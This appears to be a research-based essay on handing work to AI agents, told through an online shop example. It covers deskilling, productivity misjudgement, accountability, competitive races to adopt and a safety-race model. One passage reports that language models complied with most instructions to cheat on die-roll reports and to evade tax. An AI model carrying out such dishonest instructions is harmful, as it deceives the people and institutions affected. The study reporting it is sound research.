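When the online shop's manager decides whether to hand over refunds, then disputes, then supplier emails, she compares the labour saved with the money a mistake could cost. This comparison leaves out some harms because no single handover causes them. An employee who handles 1,000 refunds a month loses almost no practice if the agent takes one of them, but if it takes them all, the employee may be unable to tell a bad refund from a good one two years later.

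These harms also tend to appear late or affect someone other than the person deciding. The manager sees the savings this quarter, while an employee who joins in three years has to do a job she never had the chance to learn. *L* in the review rule covers only the loss from one action, so gradual harms count as zero unless someone adds them.

### How supervisors lose their skills

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft lose practice. They take over from the machine only when something has gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than usual.

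She may also know too little about what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the shop, an employee who sees only the disputes the agent passes on may not know that the courier lost a van this week, which could explain half of those disputes.

The loss of skill can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The shop's employee can judge disputes because she spent two years on simple refunds. If the agent has taken over those refunds by the time she leaves, her replacement will have to judge disputes without that practice.

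Bainbridge offered an argument with few measurements, but medicine now has some. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. The researchers counted only examinations done without the software. In the three months before it arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

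If the software caused the whole drop, the doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 when working without it (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors do worse without AI after using it.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

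| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

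Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while doctors are using AI and recover later. The Polish situation is more relevant to someone supervising an agent, because she has to catch errors while the agent is doing most of the work.

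There is also some evidence of lasting gains. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

This software only marked areas on the screen. The doctor still moved the instrument and decided what to remove, so none of the software was an agent. An agent that does the whole job would take away more practice, so the loss of skill could be larger, but these studies didn't test that.

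### Can people learn a job that AI does for them?

New supervisors first have to acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

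The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of an agent's work needs most. Shen and Tamkin think people learned this skill by making mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one in the AI group.

Results within the AI group depended on what people asked for:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
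|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing the library. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less from the user.

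Other randomised trials have found mixed overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. But in a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

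The trials' results are more consistent when broken down by how people used the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In the larger set of trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Handing a task to an agent is much more like asking for a solution than asking for an explanation or a hint, so the encouraging results may not apply to it.

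Before new employees review the agent's drafts, the shop could have them handle refunds themselves for a few months, with the agent answering their questions about policy. This takes extra labour, and not every skill is worth it. Accounting software has probably made bookkeepers worse at adding long columns of figures, but that harms few businesses. A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to catch the agent's mistakes or to do the work when the agent can't.

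### How much time does AI save?

An adopter might accept some loss of skill in return for a large saving in time, but people can badly misjudge that saving. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

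Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had reduced the time their work took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. The outside economists and machine-learning specialists whom METR asked to predict the result were further off, expecting time savings of nearly 40%.

That slowdown is now out of date. It was measured among programmers who used tools from early 2025 and knew their projects unusually well. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because some of the programmers most keen on AI refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

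People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even when it makes them faster. METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median estimates were that AI had multiplied their speed by 3 but the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected such a gap because people also use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't much need.

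METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR also analyzed seven employees' Claude Code sessions and estimated a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. The analysis's author treats these figures as a soft upper bound.

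If people overestimate how much delegation saves, they will hand over too much. With the shop's earlier figures, delegating a change of bank details is worthwhile only if it saves more than $50. If the manager believes it saves $60 when it saves $40, she will delegate it and lose $10 each time. She could check the saving by having an employee handle a random sample of requests without the agent, and timing both methods from the customer's message to the finished job, including any corrections.

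### Who answers for what the agent does?

Delegating to a machine can make it easier to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

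| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A program following the person's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on a set of examples the person chose | About 50% |
| A program with a goal the person set on a dial | About 15% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people could ask for profit without telling the program to lie. They counted only the accuracy end as honest, so they classed someone one notch away as a partial cheat. The main result also held when they measured honesty on a continuous scale.

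AI agents usually take written instructions, and in the written version of the experiment only about 25% of requests were dishonest by people's own account. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. Machines and people differed more in how often they complied. The four language models carried out about 95% of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls and about 60% in a second experiment about evading tax. People complied with only about 25% to 40%, although refusing cost them money.

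The experiments involved small sums and models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the results still suggest a risk for the shop. If the manager tells an agent to "keep refund costs down", it may reject valid claims, and she can truthfully say she never asked for that. An employee given the same instruction might object. The manager should specify the grounds for refusing a refund and forbid refusals on any others. In the experiments, the most effective safeguard was a specific prohibition at the end of the user's instructions.

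When an agent does harm, people may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

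Approval prompts can make an employee look responsible for errors she was unlikely to catch. Suppose she must review 1,000 refund requests a month, of which five are wrong, and she catches 13.6% of the wrong ones, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. On average she will approve about four of the five. The log will show her name beside each one, but not the name of the manager who gave her 1,000 prompts to read.

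The law is clearer about when companies are liable for harm caused by their AI systems than about when their employees are. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot only gave information, but a California law in force since January 2026 would also cover an agent's actions. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that others share the fault.

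MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% of an expert panel, assembled with Boston Consulting Group, agreed that companies need new management approaches to hold agentic AI accountable, and 25% disagreed. Supporters argued that agents act too fast for existing procedures and need explicit limits, whereas employees can often rely on judgement.

Among the dissenters, Ben Dias of the airline group IAG pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable for the results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai argued that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. Part of the disagreement was about the question's wording. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected that software cannot be accountable, and many people who want new management methods would agree.

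Shah is right that a company should name an accountable person before the agent starts work. But naming the employee who clicks "approve" would only create another crumple zone. The accountable person should be someone who can change the agent's limits, stop it, and decide how many people check its work, which in the shop means the manager.

### What does it cost to take the work back?

Demotion works only if someone can still do or check the agent's work. Suppose a fault in the shop's agent costs the shop $4,000 a month in wrong refunds, and the developer needs six months to fix it. If an employee reviews every refund and catches 80% of the errors, she saves the shop $3,200 a month, and her labour costs $1,500 a month. Over six months, the shop would be $10,200 better off than without the review.

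If an employee still knows the work, restarting the reviews might cost $2,000, so the owner should demote the agent. If the shop has to hire and train someone for $12,000, demotion costs more than it saves, and the owner will reasonably keep an agent she knows is faulty. The shop didn't count that $10,000 difference when it decided to let the agent work alone.

Programmers already show some signs of dependence. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

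But people who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries.

Keeping a fallback costs money too. If an employee handles 50 refunds a month without the agent, at five minutes each and a dollar a minute, the shop pays $250 a month, or $3,000 a year. In the example above, the fallback saves $10,000 each time the shop needs it, so it pays for itself if the owner expects to need it more than about once every three years. If she chooses those 50 refunds at random, she can also use them to measure how much time the agent saves.

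It is uncertain whether four hours of practice a month would be enough to preserve a skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, but didn't say how much practice is needed. In the Polish study, doctors did an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

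Bainbridge suggested simulators where hands-on work is impractical. The shop could simulate the work by having employees decide old complaints again without seeing the original outcome. Such practice cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

The fallback must be better when the work cannot stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to stay in the air. The shop can suspend refunds for two days and apologise to customers. A hospital whose agent prepares patients for discharge needs staff who can take over the same day. If the agent rarely fails, those staff will need more deliberate training, because their ordinary work gives them little practice.

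## How do competition and fear of missing out affect adoption?

Suppose one of the online shop's rivals announces that its agent now settles every dispute within a minute. The shop's owner will probably feel she has to hand over more work to her own agent soon, even though it is no more reliable than it was the day before and a mistaken change of bank details could still cost $40,000.

She may have a good reason. If customers prefer the faster shop, waiting costs her sales. She may also suspect that the rival has learned something about agents that she hasn't, or worry that investors will think she is behind the times. People call all of this fear of missing out, but lost sales, an inference from what others do and a concern for appearances each call for a different response.

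### When does being first pay?

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose two competing shops would both do best to wait until December to launch an AI agent, when agents will make fewer mistakes. If one plans to launch in December, the other can win its customers by launching in November, so the first has reason to choose October. The date keeps moving earlier until the losses from launching an immature agent cancel the advantage of being first. The leader then earns no more than the follower, and both may be worse off than if they had waited.

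This equality between leader and follower doesn't generally hold with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if being first is worth little enough, both firms can adopt late, because neither gains by adopting before the other.

The value of adopting early also depends on how long the lead lasts. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes deter its rivals from competing at all, but that this depends on whether a rival can leapfrog the leader. Firms that adopt AI agents can often leapfrog each other because they buy from the same few developers. A shop that starts next year with a better model may overtake one that spent this year working around an older model's faults. An early start is worth more if it brings something nobody can buy later, such as a record of how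 thousands of the shop's own disputes ended.

### The value of waiting

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck are known for arguing that an investment resembles a financial option if the investor can't get the money back. Investing gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance has value.

Suppose handing disputes to the agent would cost the shop $12,000 in software and retraining. The owner thinks the agent is equally likely to handle them well, saving $30,000 in total, or badly, saving nothing. The expected savings are $15,000, so adopting today is worth $3,000 on average after subtracting the cost.

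Suppose other shops' results will show within six months whether such agents work. If she waits, she spends the $12,000 only if they do, though the delay costs her $5,000 of the savings. Waiting is worth $6,500 on average, half of the $13,000 she would net if the agent works. She should wait, even though adopting today would be profitable on average. Adopting today would be better only if the delay would cost her more than $12,000 in the case where the agent works, counting customers lost to a faster rival.

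Uncertainty can keep competing firms from rushing to invest. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms deciding when to invest in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together at the date that is best for society, because the value of waiting outweighs the incentive to be first.

Waiting gains the owner little if she learns nothing new in the meantime or can easily reverse the decision. She could also have the agent decide last year's disputes with payments disconnected, without committing the $12,000. That trial might tell her more than six months of news about other shops.

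### Following other firms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how learning from one another's decisions can lead people into an informational cascade, where it makes sense for each person to copy the people before them, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose shops decide one after another whether to let an agent pay refunds. Each has run a trial that points to the right decision 70% of the time, and can see what earlier shops decided but not how their trials went. The first shop follows its own trial. If the second shop's trial contradicts the first shop's decision, the evidence is balanced and the second shop tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third shop and every shop after it should adopt even if their own trials went badly, because the first two decisions outweigh any one trial.

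With these figures, the shops settle on the wrong decision about a quarter of the time. If a hundred shops pooled their trial results, they would almost never be wrong. Without pooling, an owner may see that a hundred shops have adopted when only two shops' trial results influenced those decisions.

Cascades can also hold adoption back. If the first two shops turn down a useful agent, the rest may too. In both directions the herd acts on very little evidence, so a small amount of new public information can reverse it. This is how Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why mass behaviour is fragile. The owner should therefore ask other shops what they found, since she may learn almost nothing from their decisions alone.

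### Keeping up appearances

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and competitive bandwagons*, modelled organisations that adopt something because many others have. They distinguished institutional pressure, the fear of looking different from adopters, from competitive pressure, the fear of below-average results if the adoption succeeds for others. Competitive pressure is probably the closest these theories come to fear of missing out. A manager who makes the same mistake as all her competitors falls less far behind, and perhaps loses less reputation, than one who alone misses a success.

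Their simulations suggest that any innovation with ambiguous returns can spread this way, and that most organisations may adopt it even though most expect to lose by it. In a simplified version, ten shops estimate what an agent would earn them in a year. One expects to gain $1,000, and the others expect to lose $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $9,000. Each shop that adopts puts as much pressure on the rest as $1,500 of expected profit would. The shop that expects a gain adopts first. The shop expecting to lose $1,000 is now under $1,500 of pressure, so it adopts too. That raises the pressure to $3,000, enough for the shop expecting to lose $2,000, and the process continues until all ten have an agent, although nine expected to lose money on it.

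If the second shop had expected to lose $2,000 instead of $1,000, nobody would have followed the optimist. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf likewise found that minor differences between groups of organisations can determine whether a bandwagon starts and how far it spreads.

In a later extension of the model, *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, bandwagons occurred even when potential adopters heard about others' unprofitable experiences. Publicizing failures should help owners trying to work out whether agents are profitable, but it may have less effect on those who mainly want to look modern.

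Some companies put similar pressure on their employees. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Such rules give employees a reason to use an agent whether or not it helps, and delivery deadlines already lead some people to approve an agent's requests without reading them.

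### Rushing and waiting as games

Two simple games show how the right decision depends on the market. In each, two shops choose whether to rush, giving the agent full authority at once, or go slowly, moving it through stages. In the customer game, buyers go to the faster shop. In the copying game, buyers care little about speed, and a shop can cheaply learn from others' mistakes. The table gives one shop's profit, and the other shop faces the same choice.

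| | Customer game, rival goes slowly | Customer game, rival rushes | Copying game, rival goes slowly | Copying game, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop goes slowly | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shop rushes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the customer game, the shop earns one more by rushing than by going slowly, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the copying game, the shop earns one more by going slowly, whatever its rival does, so an owner who rushes out of fear earns less.

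The copying game assumes that somebody else, perhaps in another industry, is making mistakes to learn from. If the rival is the only source of lessons, two slow shops learn nothing. Suppose each then earns 1.5. Neither choice is then always better, and each owner would like the other to go first. With these numbers, going slowly is better if an owner thinks there is more than a one in three chance that her rival will rush.

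The risk of a rare failure can make going slowly the better choice in the customer game. Suppose rushing carries a 5% chance of a disaster that lowers the payoff by 30, a risk the table leaves out. The average loss is 1.5, so rushing yields 2.5 or 0.5 on average, which is less in both cases than the 3 or 1 from going slowly. Managers who have never seen a rare failure tend to underweight it, so they may think competition forces them to rush when it doesn't.

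These facts help a manager work out which game she is in:

| What to find out | Rushing may pay if | Waiting may pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Why customers leave | Many leave over speed and stay away | Few mention it |
| What an early start brings | Records or skills that nobody can buy later | Software that everyone can buy next year |
| What other firms reveal | They keep their mistakes secret | Their mistakes are public and relevant |
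| What a failure costs | Little, and the firm can reverse it | A great deal, or the harm is permanent |

A shop can be in the customer game for one task and the copying game for another. The owner could ask departing customers why they left. If five a month leave because refunds are slow, and each is worth $30 a year in profit, a month's delay costs her $150 a year. That might justify speeding up refunds, which the agent already handles well. It doesn't justify giving the agent unreviewed control of suppliers' bank details, because customers don't choose a shop for how quickly it updates them.

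### A race that cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a more dangerous contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

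Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* on average, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at:

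*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams or more enmity, and safer when μ is high, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when the leader's safety level is:

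*s* = Δ/*e*

At maximum enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.1 keeps a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. With a margin of 1, it could maintain full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Importance of skill, μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
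|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

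In the model, safety is only a handicap. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. That objection applies strongly to the shop, because an agent that refunds the wrong people won't attract many customers.

Adopters also differ from the teams in the model because many shops can succeed at once, and one shop's failure mostly harms itself, its customers and its suppliers. The model's percentages therefore don't apply to them, but learning that a rival is close may have a similar effect. An owner who hears how far ahead a rival is can be tempted to cut corners. An industry body could help by leaving out rankings of who has automated most and publishing failures, so that owners can avoid repeating them.

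### What executives report

Many executives admit to this pressure. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April of that year. Sixty-four percent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". In the UK and Ireland, 66% felt they had to take more risks than their rivals to stay ahead, according to IBM's *2025 CEO study*.

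Most of these executives apparently prefer caution yet invest early. People would behave this way in the customer game, where everyone would rather go slowly together, but they would also do so in a cascade or a bandwagon. We therefore can't tell from the survey which pressure they are responding to.

They also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. Half of the executives said that rapid investment had left them with disconnected technology. A 25% success rate can still be profitable if the successes earn more than the failures lose, but IBM gives no figures for either.

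IBM sells AI, so it has an interest in the fear that its study measured. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes in the study's foreword that leaders who don't use AI and their own data are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". The question about falling behind was about technologies in general, so the 64% figure doesn't show how many executives rushed to adopt AI agents.

In a more recent survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people directly about agents in May and June. Among those at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

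Profits have not followed so far. Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant was also flat, at 6%. Yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

This doesn't show that agents are unprofitable. The profit question covers all kinds of AI, returns may take longer than a year, and eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. But the result gives an owner little reason to believe that her rivals are already making large profits from agents. Job cuts were also less common than expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

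The people who decide on adoption may notice fewer of its drawbacks. Forty-seven percent of middle managers and ordinary employees reported at least one strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue or too much output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that the successful 6% were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check a model's output. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most functions. Companies can evidently adopt agents quickly and still be deliberate about checks. But this group has only 92 respondents, and richer or better-run companies may be more likely to do both. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI.

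### A company told to double its output

He and colleagues tracked more than two years of work at one company under strong pressure. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

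The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Output changed little when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, then kept rising with use. The main estimate by He et al. is that AI had multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026, with the rest of the doubling reflecting company-wide changes. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and other methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically insignificant.

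There was little sign that people had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

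These percentages understate the shift because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment from a human reviewer also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were still doing more than before. The target did not measure any of these changes.

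He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes the company had to reverse, or in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but these measures don't cover security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the company paid more than ten times as much per pull request.

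The results also bear on whether firms benefit from starting early. Developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and about twice its earlier level after nine. If everyone needs nine months of practice, a firm that starts a year late will stay behind for a while. But the models improved during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. If better models caused much of the gain, a late starter could catch up quickly.

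### More code, fewer finished products

When developers double their pull requests, customers get less than twice as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

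Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as review. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simple version of their model, with one automated stage and one human stage of equal weight, doubling the code raises final output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

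App stores fit the pattern. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. However, the study covers mainly public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

These results give an owner who fears falling behind a reason to discount a rival's claim that agents have tripled its output, since the rival's customers may have noticed very little. They also show that if human review limits how much a company can release, the company will be under pressure to speed up by removing it. The company that He and colleagues studied partly did so. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer instead suggests smaller teams and more people on the later stages of the work.

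None of these studies isolates the effect of fear. The surveys record what executives believe about their own motives, and He and colleagues had no similar company without a target to compare against. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling a random half of a group of managers how many of their rivals use agents, then comparing the permissions that both halves grant. There is little causal evidence of that kind, so it is uncertain how much competition leads companies to give agents more authority rather than just buy them sooner.

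### The cost of going slowly

Caution also costs money. The shop handles about 1,000 refunds a month, so an employee can carefully read 400 drafts in twelve days. If all 400 are correct and the owner still requires six months of review, the extra review costs about $6,600 after subtracting the losses it prevents.

Delay can also hurt people outside the firm. If AI was the reason the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found more polyps, a hospital that waited another year for better evidence would have missed polyps it could have found. The case for acting early is weaker for an agent that acts by itself than for software that only advises a doctor, but both decisions should account for what patients lose by waiting.

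A careful firm can also lose so much business that its care no longer protects anyone. If the shop's customers all switch to a rival whose agent pays refunds with no limits or checks, they are worse off than if the shop had moved a little faster and kept them. A manager could use this argument to excuse almost anything, so it should count only if she can show that customers are leaving.

### How to take the pressure off

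An owner can start using an agent quickly and still grant it authority slowly. When the rival makes its announcement, she could have her agent draft decisions on disputes the same week, while an employee makes every payment. This takes some labour, but it starts the record she will need to promote the agent and gives her something to tell investors.

Her criteria for promotion should already be in writing by then. If the rule requires 300 carefully read drafts in a row without an error, news about a rival can justify collecting those drafts sooner, but not accepting 200. The rule may be too strict, so she could allow changes to it, but only after a two-week delay and with the accountant's agreement, to prevent anyone from rewriting it on the day of the announcement.

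To avoid joining a cascade, the manager and the accountant could each write down what they expect the agent to save and lose before they discuss the rival or each other's views. They should also look for firms that tried an agent and gave it up, because a supplier's list of satisfied customers leaves those firms out.

He and colleagues advise companies to pair any output goal with goals for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a person. If the shop wants to settle disputes twice as fast, it could also require that an employee read a random 5% of decisions and that the error rate stay below 1%. If the software firm had set a minimum for human review, the fall from 89% to 68% would have counted as a missed target.

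In a true customer game, one careful owner can't solve the problem alone, because she earns 1 while her rival earns 4. A payment provider could help both shops with a common rule that made them hold large first payments for a day, or that set a fee for refusing higher than the gain from rushing. Each could then go slowly and earn 3 instead of 2. AI developers face a similar problem with their own pledges and pauses. A private agreement between the two shops to hold back would be riskier, since it might break competition law. In the copying game no such rule is needed, because going slowly is already the better choice.

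## What have AI developers done with their own agents?

AI developers also adopt agents themselves, giving their newest models coding, research and testing work before customers can use them. They can monitor those models far more closely than the online shop can monitor its refund agent. Because they compete with one another, their record shows how well expert adopters keep to staged delegation under competitive pressure.

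### How much work do developers hand over?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate counts work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A constant bias couldn't explain such a large rise, but if a newer model made the later ratings, part of the rise might come from the change of rater.

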